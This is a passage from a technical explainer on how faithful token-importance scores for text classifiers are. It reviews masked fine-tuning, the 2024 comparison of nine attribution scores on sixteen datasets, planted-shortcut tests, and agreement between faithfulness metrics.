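No statistical test can prove that masked text is familiar to the model, because familiarity is the null hypothesis, which a test can only reject or fail to reject. Madsen and colleagues recommend checking repeatedly with different methods, but note that few suitable methods exist.

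Developers also have to prepare the model before they need to explain it. If a bank already uses an ordinarily fine-tuned classifier, masked fine-tuning would give it a second model, and tests of that model would not show which scores are faithful for the first. Madsen and colleagues raise the same objection to retraining, and they avoid it only if the bank deploys the prepared model. The two models would not be interchangeable even if they were equally accurate, because training with missing words may encourage a model to use both "great" and "superb", where an ordinary model might have relied on one.

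Madsen and colleagues claim that masked fine-tuning also makes the scores themselves more faithful, but no experiment isolates this effect. They did not run the masking test on ordinarily fine-tuned models, because masked text would be unfamiliar to those models and make the result invalid. Instead, they argue on theoretical grounds that LOO and Beam need familiar masks to work as intended, and they compare gradient scores with earlier results from Recursive ROAR. The gradient norm's RACU on SST2 was 26% in those results and 40% after masked fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this comparison is imperfect, because the models differ and label leakage could have lowered the earlier figure. A task with planted clues could provide a better test, because researchers can judge a score on it without masking anything, although the result might not carry over to ordinary tasks.

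### Familiar masking as part of the definition

In 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues proposed a definition of faithfulness that includes familiarity in its validity condition. They cite masked fine-tuning as an example that meets this condition for input tokens. Andreas Madsen also worked on the earlier paper on masked fine-tuning, so the 2026 definition builds on that method but does not independently confirm it.

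Their own model receives masked text from the start of training. For each text, the software draws a masking level between 0 and 1, masks each token with that probability, and trains the model to restore the missing tokens. They argue that this gives stronger guarantees than fine-tuning because it shapes the model's internal representations as they form instead of restructuring them later.

Validity concerns the model and the kind of masking, so it cannot make a score accurate. That is the role of their other condition, agreement, which limits the error in a predicted change:

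|actual change in the output − change predicted by the scores| ≤ ξ

Suppose the invented model was trained on every combination of masks, so that validity holds, and that the predicted fall in output is the sum of the masked words' scores. LOO then predicts the effect of masking any single word exactly, so it passes with a tolerance ξ of 0. When "great" and "superb" are both masked, it predicts no change, but the output falls by 3 points. Integrated gradients correctly predicts the 3-point fall for the pair, but it predicts a fall of 1.5 points when only "great" is masked, which does not change the output.

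## Reading the comparison of nine scores on sixteen datasets

Madsen and colleagues presented their comparison of nine scores in July 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They conclude that the masking-based scores (LOO and Beam) are "consistently the most faithful". Their full results support this for signed scores but not for absolute ones.

### How they ran the comparison

Madsen and colleagues tested two sizes of RoBERTa, base (125 million parameters) and large (355 million). They applied masked fine-tuning to both, then ran the masking test in steps of 10% with re-scoring. Integrated gradients used 20 steps, and Beam used a width of 10. The sixteen test sets range from 56 texts (CB) to 40,430 (QQP).

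Each result is an average over five copies of the model. The 95% intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws five results at random from the five available, allowing repeats, and records how much the average varies. The intervals therefore show how much a result depends on which copies are used. With only five copies, a single bad training run can make an interval very wide. On CB, the base model's performance on unmasked text averaged 65%, with an interval from 17% to 83%.

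Two scores may differ even when their intervals overlap. All nine scores explain the same five copies, so comparing two scores copy by copy would detect smaller differences than comparing their separate intervals. The published tables give only the separate intervals.

### Results on four datasets

The table gives RACU for the base model on film-review sentences (SST2), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), artificial question answering (bAbI-2) and hospital records (Anemia). A random order would get 0%, and signed scores can exceed 100%.

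| Score | SST2 | BoolQ | bAbI-2 | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 187% | 261% | 139% | not run |
| LOO, signed | 171% | 323% | 136% | 165% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 106% | 118% | 136% | 162% |
| LOO, absolute | 55% | 65% | 96% | 49% |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45% | about 38% | 98% | 52% |
| Gradient norm, L2 | 40% | 50% | 96% | 62% |
| Gradient norm, L1 | 40% | 50% | 96% | 62% |
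| Input times gradient, absolute | 24% | 21% | 92% | 43% |
| Input times gradient, signed | −12% | −16% | 66% | 25% |

It is safest to read the table down the columns. Signed LOO has a much higher RACU on BoolQ than on bAbI-2, but its ACU, the area before division, is lower (26 points against 40). RACU is inflated on BoolQ because masking random tokens lowers accuracy only a little, which makes the divisor small. A small divisor also produces the study's highest figure, 400% for Beam on RTE, which has an interval about 200 points wide.

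The choice between the L1 and L2 norms hardly mattered. With the base model, the two versions of the gradient norm were less than one point apart on every dataset, even though they can rank tokens differently.

The absolute scores all lie between 92% and 98% on bAbI-2 and between 88% and 92% on the Diabetes records. Madsen and colleagues infer that only a few words are critical in these tasks and suggest that this may make them poor benchmarks. If almost any sensible score finds the critical words, the dataset cannot show which score is better.

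### How far the headline holds

Signed LOO or Beam comes first on all sixteen datasets, with both the base and the large model. This strongly supports the headline claim, although both scores have an advantage in this test. They use the same placeholder as the test, and Beam searches for an order that does well on a very similar measure. Madsen and colleagues say the result is to be expected because these scores benefit from the model's training on masked text.

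Signed LOO's lead over signed integrated gradients is sometimes small. With the base model, their intervals overlap on CB, Anemia and the three bAbI tasks. On bAbI-2, integrated gradients is slightly ahead of LOO (136.3% against 136.0%), and Beam is the only masking score that beats it. On Anemia, LOO leads by 3 points but took about six times as long to compute. The gap is large on most of the other datasets. On IMDB, for example, LOO scores 131% and integrated gradients 77%.

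Among absolute scores, the headline fails. Another score beats absolute LOO on at least eight of the sixteen datasets with the base model:

| Dataset | Best absolute score | Its RACU | RACU of absolute LOO | Do the intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | Gradient norm | 62.2% | 49.2% | no |
| Diabetes | Gradient norm | 91.8% | 89.0% | no |
| IMDB | Gradient norm | 47.8% | 39.8% | yes |
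| RTE | Gradient norm | 73.9% | 73.2% | yes |
| bAbI-1 | Integrated gradients | 93.7% | 91.2% | yes |
| bAbI-2 | Integrated gradients | 98.3% | 96.3% | yes |
| CB | Integrated gradients | 67.5% | 67.4% | yes |
| bAbI-3 | Input times gradient | 101.2% | 97.0% | yes |

Most of these differences are too small to establish a winner. But absolute LOO doesn't lead on these datasets either, so the word "consistently" is inaccurate. The gradient norm is clearly ahead only on Anemia and Diabetes, and the difference is large only on Anemia.

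Both datasets consist of long hospital records that, according to Madsen and colleagues, contain many redundancies. LOO is known to handle redundancy poorly, and long texts make this worse because each 10% step masks dozens of tokens at once. This would explain the result, but nobody has tested the explanation, and signed LOO still ranks first on the same records.

Absolute LOO does better with the large model, overtaking the gradient norm on IMDB (36% against about 29%) and RTE. The gradient norm still leads on Anemia (48% against 40%) and Diabetes (91% against 87%), which are the clearest exceptions at both model sizes.

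The gradient norm also compares well with absolute integrated gradients. With the base model, it has the higher RACU on nine of the sixteen datasets, including BoolQ, IMDB and Anemia, and it needs only a twentieth of the passes. Someone who wants an absolute score therefore has little reason to use integrated gradients without first testing it on their model.

The extra passes are easier to justify for signed scores. Signed integrated gradients beats the gradient norm on every dataset except CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. It also beats absolute LOO on nearly every dataset, with CoLA again the clear exception (28% against 58%). In this test, keeping the sign usually matters more than choosing masking over gradients.

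### Where leave-one-out beats the search

Beam could not handle the long texts in IMDB, bAbI-3, Anemia and Diabetes, so signed LOO leads on those four without having faced its strongest competitor. Of the other twelve, Beam leads on nine with the base model, and LOO leads on three:

| Dataset | LOO, signed | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 323.1% | 261.4% |
| CoLA | 177.2% | 172.7% |
| bAbI-1 | 129.9% | 129.2% |

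The intervals overlap for CoLA and bAbI-1, so only BoolQ needs an explanation. LOO also scores higher than Beam on BoolQ with the large model, at 243% compared with 204%, but those intervals overlap.

Madsen and colleagues blame the limited width of the beam, but they did not try other widths. Limited width is a weak explanation for why beam search does worse than LOO, because LOO is itself like a search of width 1, and usually a cruder one when re-scoring happens only after every 10%. A beam of width 10 should rarely do worse on the quantity both methods are meant to lower.

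A more likely cause is that Beam and the test measure different things. Beam maximises comprehensiveness, while the BoolQ test measures accuracy. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90, and that two masking orders differ only in their first two steps:

| Order | Before masking | After one mask | After two masks | Sum of the falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
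| B | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Beam selects order A because its total fall in probability is larger. LOO starts with order B because its first fall is larger. With two classes, the answer becomes wrong once its probability drops below one half, which happens after one mask in order B and after two in order A. LOO therefore does better on accuracy, and a wider beam would not help. Computing the comprehensiveness of both rankings on BoolQ would show whether beam width is the problem. If Beam does better on comprehensiveness but still worse on accuracy, the width is not the cause.

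The paper lists BoolQ's passage as the masked text and its question as the text that stays visible, but the run times suggest the opposite. LOO needs more passes when there are more tokens to score, but integrated gradients does not. On bAbI-2, with about 100 tokens per text, LOO took about four times as long as integrated gradients. On BoolQ, Madsen and colleagues report only 16 minutes for LOO and 39 for integrated gradients.

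LOO could hardly have been the faster of the two if it had scored every token of a passage, which typically has more than 100. Beam also seems not to have scored whole passages, since it took 33 minutes for BoolQ's 3,270 texts, compared with almost 21 hours for the 1,000 texts of bAbI-2. The BoolQ times would fit scoring only the questions, which have about ten tokens each.

If this inference is right, the BoolQ figures show which words matter in the question but not in the passage. The beam's width would also be an even less likely explanation, because a search of width 10 is unlikely to go wrong on only ten tokens.

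### Why signed input times gradient does so badly

With the base model, signed input times gradient has the lowest RACU of the nine scores on every dataset, though several others are almost as low on bAbI-3. On seven datasets (SST2, BoolQ, MRPC, CoLA, IMDB, QNLI and QQP), its whole interval lies below zero, so it is worse than random order. With the large model, its average is also negative on more than half of the datasets.

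Taking the absolute value of input-times-gradient scores improves their faithfulness on all sixteen datasets. The sizes of these scores therefore carry some information about importance, but the signs make the ranking worse. For integrated gradients and LOO, the signed versions do better on almost all the datasets.

Madsen and colleagues find the result surprising and do not identify a cause. In response, they suggest integrated gradients without multiplying by the input, but they did not test that variant. The multiplication cannot be the whole problem, because signed integrated gradients includes it and is often the best score after LOO and Beam.

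A score can have a negative RACU even if its signs are wrong no more often than right. Removing the effects of "slow" and "film" from the invented model leaves f = 3(a + b − ab). A score for this model could get all the sizes right, with equal values for "great" and "superb" and zeros for the other two words, while a coin toss decides the sign of each nonzero value. Each word keeps its sign throughout the masking.

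| Tokens masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | RACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Correct sizes, absolute | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47% |
| Correct sizes, random signs (average) | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 | −6% |

In three of the four sign combinations, at least one of the two words gets a minus sign and is masked last. Either word alone keeps the output at 3, so the output stays high until the end. A random order would often have masked both words by then. So when evidence is redundant, uninformative signs can turn a useful absolute score into a signed score that is worse than chance, which is the pattern on SST2.

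This leaves the question of why the signs would be so unreliable. A possible reason is the rescaling in RoBERTa's first layer, which acts on the sum of a token's embedding e and its position information p. Multiplying that sum by a constant has almost no effect on the result, so the derivatives g must satisfy

(e + p) · g ≈ 0, and therefore e · g ≈ −p · g

The left side of the second equation is the token's input-times-gradient score. The right side is the negative of the score that the same formula would give to the position information. Making the token's embedding slightly longer can change the output only by shifting the balance between word and position. Input times gradient measures the effect of that small shift while the word is fully present. Masking the word is a very different change, and its effect may have a different sign.

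Integrated gradients also reflects what happens when the word first appears, which could explain why it does so much better. But the structure of the first layer can be at most part of the explanation, because the equation holds for every dataset and signed input times gradient still does reasonably well on some of them, with 61% on bAbI-1 and 51% on Diabetes. Counting how often input times gradient and LOO have the same sign for the same token would test this directly.

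### Comparison with retraining

For eight of the datasets, Madsen and colleagues set their results beside the earlier ones from Recursive ROAR. They compare the gradient norm and the absolute versions of input times gradient and integrated gradients, which makes 24 pairs of figures. The new figure is higher in all 24. Here are ten of them for the base model:

| Dataset | Gradient norm, retrained | Gradient norm, masked fine-tuning | Integrated gradients, retrained | Integrated gradients, masked fine-tuning |
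|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 26% | 40% | 33% | 45% |
| IMDB | 25% | 48% | 35% | 35% |
| Anemia | 18% | 62% | 13% | 52% |
| Diabetes | 58% | 92% | 26% | 91% |
| bAbI-3 | 34% | 97% | −28% | 101% |

The paper says that the new approach "drastically outperforms" the old one on faithfulness. The new approach does score higher, but at least three things changed at once.

The models are different, and RACU depends on the model as well as on the explanation.

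The new test also avoids label leakage, which Madsen and colleagues think explains why the older curves go up and down and have wider intervals. The intervals did shrink on bAbI-3, where the one for integrated gradients fell from 67 points with retraining to 8 with the new test. On IMDB, however, the interval for the gradient norm grew from 5 points to 19, so leakage cannot explain all of the variation.

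The gradients may also have improved. Masked fine-tuning makes a model robust to missing words, and Madsen and colleagues cite work on images where gradient methods behaved better on robust models. If the same holds for text, part of the increase on SST2 from 26% to 40% is a real gain in faithfulness. The comparison cannot separate this gain from the effects of a different model and a better test.

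Even the order of the scores can change. On IMDB, integrated gradients beat the gradient norm with retraining (35% against 25%) but lose to it with masked fine-tuning (35% against 48%). An older result for one of these scores is therefore a poor guide to how it will rank on a model prepared for masking. The older results include no figures for LOO or Beam, so they cannot be used to test the main claim about masking.

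### What has followed since 2024

No replication of the nine-score comparison seems to have appeared by October 2026. Computing all the scores took about 2,760 GPU-hours on cards of a 2017 design, so computing time is not an obvious obstacle. For now, the results describe sixteen classification tasks and two sizes of a 2019 model that is very small by current standards.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with images, describes masking methods as generally faithful but slow, and gradient methods as fast but usually less faithful, especially for some kinds of network. This is close to the 2024 headline finding, but it is only indirect evidence because the paper is summarising earlier research and does not retest the nine scores.

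*DeepFaith* (2025) did run such tests on image classifiers, using ten measures of faithfulness. The table shows the average rank of two methods in three of the paper's comparisons, where a lower rank is better.

| Comparison | Masking | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| Second | 6.5 | 12.3 |
| Third | 8.4 | 12.2 |

Input times gradient, the weakest method on RoBERTa, beats masking in one of the three. These are different models, data and measures, so the result does not overturn the ranking for text, but it makes it risky to assume that the ranking will hold for an untested model.

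## Checking the ranking with other tests

Signed LOO and Beam lead the 2024 comparison, but part of their lead may come from their resemblance to the test.

### The circularity objection

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The masking test judges a ranking by how far masking its top tokens lowers the model's performance.
2. LOO and Beam also get their rankings by masking tokens and recording the output, and they use the same placeholder as the test.
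3. Beam searches for the order that lowers the output most, which is nearly what the test rewards.
4. LOO and Beam could therefore lead because they resemble the test, even if they are no more faithful than other scores.

The first two premises are true by construction. The third is only roughly true of the 2024 comparison, where Beam and the test measured slightly different quantities. A method that resembles the test also doesn't always rank first. Absolute LOO also uses the test's placeholder, but the gradient norm clearly beats it on two sets of hospital records.

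In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) go further and argue that a masking test is itself an attribution method. If the test deletes a single token, the drop it records is that token's LOO score. On this view, the test measures how similar two attribution methods are, not how faithful either one is.

One study compared three methods on a BERT classifier for SST2: leave-one-out (LOO) with deleted words, input marginalisation, and HEDGE, which scores a phrase by replacing the rest of the text with padding. As in Pham and colleagues' tests, which method did best depended on how words were replaced.

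| Test | LOO | Input marginalisation | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the important words using BERT | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Pad the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare methods, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Padding the unimportant words tests whether the important ones are enough for the prediction, not whether the prediction depends on them. When the test removed the important words, HEDGE came last with both kinds of replacement, so the choice of replacement affected only the comparison between the other two methods, whose scores were close. A small lead in a masking test may therefore come from the choice of replacement, but this is a less likely explanation for a large one, such as signed LOO's 65-point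 lead over signed integrated gradients on SST2.

### Whether optimising the metric is legitimate

Zhou and Shah consider the search legitimate as long as comprehensiveness measures quality. They add that definitions and evaluations are interchangeable, because any metric defines an explanation (the one that maximises it) and any explanation method defines a metric (closeness to its output).

This interchangeability also limits the reply. For the invented model f = 1.5d, somebody could define quality as closeness to a heat map that highlights only "great". That heat map would be perfect by definition, although the model ignores the word. So a high value is informative only if there is an independent reason to accept the metric. There is such a reason for comprehensiveness when the claim is that a prediction depends on certain words, because removing them tests that claim directly. The reason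 is weaker when the claim is about how the model processes complete texts.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how far the two claims can come apart. The title refers to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. They modified BERT classifiers to respond differently to texts with words removed, while leaving the predictions and explanations for complete texts unchanged. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose sharply:

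| Explanation | Original classifier | Modified classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words scored better on comprehensiveness with the modified classifier than LIME did with the original. Beam searches over rankings without changing the model, but the result still shows that comprehensiveness measures how a model treats incomplete texts, which may reveal little about how it treats complete ones.

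Masked fine-tuning narrows this gap but may not close it. Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, a set of metrics that use a separate model trained on randomly masked text. Explanations that merely encoded the predicted label got the best possible results on these metrics.

### Metrics that the search did not optimise

Zhou and Shah evaluated Beam's rankings on four other metrics to check whether it had overfitted to its own target. They compared Beam with five other methods and a random ranking.

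| Metric | Beam | Best of the others | Beam's place out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision flip (higher is better) | 25.0% | LOO, 26.4% | 3 |
| Share of words removed before the decision flips (lower is better) | 25.2% | LIME, 28.1% | 1 |
| Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.438 | LOO, 1.000 | 3 |
| Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.423 | Random, 0.599 | 5 |

LOO scores best on two of these tests by construction. The insertion rank correlation tests whether the output rises steadily as words are added back, from least to most important. Zhou and Shah consider it flawed because a good signed ranking puts opposing words last, so the test adds them first and the output falls. In the invented model, the best order gives outputs of 0, −2, −1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 as the words return. The drop to −2 lowers this order's score, even though it ranks "slow" correctly.

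Beam also does well on the other three metrics, which suggests that it is not tuned to one formula. The circularity objection still applies, because all four metrics, like the search, delete words from the same model's input.

A search might also exploit quirks of the model, such as a word that changes the output only after one particular set of other words has been removed. Zhou and Shah tested for this by adding random noise to the ranks, which swaps some words in the ranking. A ranking that relied on exact sequences should then score much worse. With noise that had a standard deviation of up to four ranks, in sentences averaging 19 words, Beam's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of the other methods but remained the highest. This check could miss quirks that do not depend on the exact order.

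### Planted words

A planted clue gives a more independent test than comprehensiveness, because the search can compute comprehensiveness but has no access to the list of planted words. It therefore cannot directly optimise its result on the planted-clue test.

Zhou and Shah gave film-review sentences random labels, so that the original words no longer predicted the label, and then added clues that did. A short clue was one word at the beginning or end, such as "terrible" or "excellent", and a long clue was a whole sentence. In the replacement version, they chose small words and punctuation marks throughout the text according to the label, for example "a" for one class and "the" for the other. They also ran each version with clues in only one class.

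The table shows precision. If a text has n planted words, precision is the share of them among the n highest-ranked words.

| Method | Short, both classes | Short, one class | Long, both classes | Long, one class | Replacement, both classes | Replacement, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LOO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
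| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Gradient norm | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Beam and LOO find every short clue, which circularity cannot explain. Beam also clearly outperforms the other methods on long clues in one class. Zhou and Shah attribute this to the test's design, because deleting the planted sentence leaves a text that looks like the other class, which is the kind of change Beam searches for.

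On the replacement task, LOO does worse than the gradient norm, with Beam between them. Redundancy probably hurts LOO here, since about 27% of the words change with the label and masking one of them leaves many others. The correct answer is also less certain, because a model could learn to use "a" and "the" and ignore the punctuation. A faithful score would then miss many of the planted tokens, and we would expect low precision for every method.

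### Shortcuts in real datasets

Random labels leave a model nothing to learn except the clue. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the real task and planted a shortcut alongside it:

1. Choose a type of shortcut.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert special tokens and set the labels by the shortcut. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
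3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Check that both models do about equally well on ordinary texts.
5. Check that the model trained with the shortcut classifies nearly all texts containing it correctly, while the other model does no better than chance.
6. Compute importance scores and see whether the special tokens come first.

They used three types of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token decides the label. In another, a token decides the label only if a second special token is present. In the last, the order of two tokens decides it. For the two-token shortcuts, they put one of the tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that this token alone would not indicate the label.

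The datasets were SST2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Models trained with shortcuts classified at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly, compared with 50% for the others. Here is the average precision over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut:

| Score | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, L2 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Mean of the derivatives | 0.42 | 0.35 |
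| Input times gradient | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros as reference | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) as reference | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 partial texts | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The best score for BERT is one of the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, may make its gradients less noisy.

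The step that turns a token's derivatives into one number matters as much as the method. For BERT, the L1 and L2 norms gave the same results, but using a mean instead lowered precision from 0.98 to 0.42. Multiplying the derivatives by the embedding was hardly better than the mean.

A method that finds one shortcut may not find a slightly harder one. For the LSTM on IMDB, input times gradient had a precision of 1.00 when the shortcut was a single token but 0.35 when that token needed a second one. Methods with similar precision can also differ in how far down the ranking they place the shortcut tokens. On the toxicity data with ordered pairs, the LSTM's gradient norm and mean gradient had precisions of 0.56 and 0.60. But to find both shortcut tokens, a user would have to read down to the 13th token on average with the norm and to the 21st with the mean.

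LIME's results depended on what replaced the hidden words. With BERT on SST2 and the shortcut that needs a second token, its precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning did not use the mask token.

They recommend the L2 gradient norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens decides a BERT model's label. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.98 and 0.44 is large. They did not test LOO or Beam, so the study cannot show whether those two belong at the top of the ranking.

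The study conflicts with the 2024 comparison on gradient scores, where signed integrated gradients beat the gradient norm on all but one dataset. One likely reason is that a planted token always supports the label in the study's texts, so an absolute score loses little by ignoring direction. In the masking test, however, a score does better if it leaves opposing tokens in place. The models and their training also differed.

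### Why a planted truth may not carry over

Madsen, Meade and colleagues consider planted shortcuts in real data the most valid of the earlier tests they review. But they object that a model may behave very differently on texts with a planted shortcut than on texts without one, and that its explanations may differ too.

A shortcut concentrates the evidence in one or two tokens, whereas a real review spreads it over many words that overlap and conflict. LOO would easily find a single decisive token and still give zero to overlapping words such as "great" and "superb". Zhou and Shah note another limit, that researchers can test only the kinds of reasoning they know how to plant.

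A good result therefore shows that a score can reveal that type of shortcut in that type of model. A bad result is harder to dismiss, because a user has little reason to trust a score on more complicated evidence if it cannot find one token that decides the label.

### How well the metrics agree with one another

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which two metrics swap the best and worst of four methods. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", sufficiency ranked LOO best and LIME worst, while the share of words removed before the model's decision flips ranked LIME best and LOO worst.

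To decide which metrics to trust, the study measured their diagnosticity, the probability that a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations. Since nobody knows which explanation is more faithful, the study paired explanations from established methods with random scores, on the assumption that the established method was usually better. The table gives averages over three datasets.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Forward passes per text |
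|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 5 |
| Insertion correlation | 73% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the decision flips | 68% | 39 |
| Correlation of scores with single-token deletions | 67% | 87 |
| Decision flip | 8% | 1 |

Decision flip does badly because removing one word seldom changes the class, so most pairs tie. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which do well and take little computation.

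Their assumption brings back some of the circularity. LOO is one of the established methods, so a metric that removes words gets credit for giving a higher score to a method that also removes words. The established methods also include the mean gradient, which did poorly in the shortcut study. Even if the assumption is correct, comprehensiveness did not score the better explanation higher in 23% of pairs. It is therefore weak evidence about a single heat map, though averaging over many texts helps.

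Diagnosticity also varies between studies. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports only 39% for a normalised version of comprehensiveness, on partly different datasets. A "soft" version that accounts for the sizes of the scores reached 53%. Even with this improvement, different metrics in that paper ranked different attribution methods first.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) relies less on assumed answers by editing models, and it applies diagnosticity to explanations written in sentences. For example, if a model denies that Rihanna is a researcher because she is a singer, an explanation citing her album sales is unfaithful. The paper evaluates metrics for written explanations, so its results do not show which token-importance score is best.

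### What integrated gradients cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness does not make integrated gradients reliable for questions about small changes to an input. Completeness means that the scores add up to a real change in the output, which makes integrated gradients look safer than a plain gradient.

An integrated gradients score doesn't show whether slightly increasing an input would raise or lower the output. For example, two functions of a single input x might both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first rises in a straight line. The second rises to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. With a reference input of 0, integrated gradients must give x = 1 a score of 1 for both functions because of completeness. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first function's output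 and lowers the second's.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and also linear. Linear here means that when a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. Suppose a user wants to distinguish two behaviours near the actual input, such as rising and falling, using only the scores. For any decision rule,

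specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent, both for the least favourable model. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further away, as most neural networks can, and a reference outside that neighbourhood. The guarantee fails in the worst case, so integrated gradients may still work well for a particular model. However, in experiments on tables and images, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing. Plain gradients, which are informative about sufficiently small changes, could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

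These experiments did not include text, and the theorem does not directly cover a choice between only two values, such as present and masked. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times, and this advice still applies. LOO is such a query for one word in one text.

Faithful scores can also mislead users about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical relation to the outcome but help a model interpret other inputs. Suppose one input is a patient's true value plus a measurement error, and a second input records the error. A good model subtracts the second input from the first, although the error alone reveals nothing about the patient. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all assign importance to such inputs, and so do masking tests. These scores are faithful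 because the model uses the inputs, but a clinician would be wrong to read the heat map as a list of symptoms related to the disease.

### Choosing a second test

The second test should match the claim that the user wants to make.

| Claim | Second test |
|---|---|
| The prediction depends on these words | Mask them together, then repeat with another replacement that the model handles well |
| These words are enough for the prediction | Keep only these words |
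| Changing this word would change the output | Make the change and run the model |
| The score would reveal a shortcut | Plant that type of shortcut in the same kind of data and model |
| One method is better in general | Repeat the comparison on several models and tasks |
| This word is related to the outcome in the world | Analyse the data, since no importance score can show this |

Agreement with people is a popular but poor check because it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. For example, Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about a text, and it gave the same answer 64% of the time after they removed the questions. A person would usually need the question, so a faithful explanation of the model's answer may not match a person's.

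The other test is stability, which requires similar texts to have similar explanations. Ju and colleagues built a sentiment model that selects some of a text's words and classifies the text using only those. In 32% of texts, replacing up to 10% of the words with close substitutes could make the model select an entirely different set without changing its prediction, so a correct explanation would have had to change too.

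When two tests disagree about which score is better, the following order of checks usually finds the reason:

1. Make sure that both tests use the same model, class, output and sign convention. Repeat the comparison if they do not.
2. Compare the claims. If one test measures dependence and the other support, let the intended use decide.
3. Change only the replacement. If the winner changes, treat the scores as tied unless one replacement is clearly more familiar to the model.
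4. If a planted test disagrees with a masking test, follow the planted test when searching for that type of shortcut, and the masking test when asking which words a prediction on ordinary text depends on.
5. If the disagreement remains, report both results and do not name a winner.

For example, if a developer suspects that a BERT classifier relies on a stray code in its training data, they have good reason to start with the gradient norm, even though signed LOO does better in masking tests. After finding a suspicious token this way, the developer can mask it in a sample of texts to see whether the token changes the output and in which direction.

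## Comparing scores on generative language models

The 2024 ranking comes from classifiers, whereas generative models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen write text. At each step, a generative model reads the prompt and the text it has written so far, then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Researchers call these models causal because each position can use only the tokens before it.

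Scoring the tokens of a prompt therefore requires deciding which number to explain, how to combine the scores for many output tokens, and what to put in place of a hidden word. Published comparisons differ in these choices, so their rankings are limited evidence for or against the ranking for classifiers.

### Choosing the output to explain

The easiest case is a prompt that asks for a one-word answer, such as "Positive" or "Negative". The logit or probability of the answer token can serve as f(x), much as for a classifier. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) treats sentiment and yes-or-no questions this way.

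As with classifiers, a score for the answer's own logit does not capture how a word makes the answer more likely by lowering the logits of its competitors. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit despite this gap because gradients of the probability vanish when the model is very confident.

For a longer response r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>n</sub> to a prompt p, the usual choice is the log-probability of the whole response:

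log P(r | p) = Σ log P(r<sub>t</sub> | p, r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>t−1</sub>), summed from t = 1 to n

The response has to stay fixed while the prompt changes. If the model wrote a new response to each masked prompt, we would have to compare two texts instead of subtracting two probabilities of the same response. The software therefore feeds the original response back in with the masked prompt and computes the probability of each token, which takes one forward pass for the whole response.

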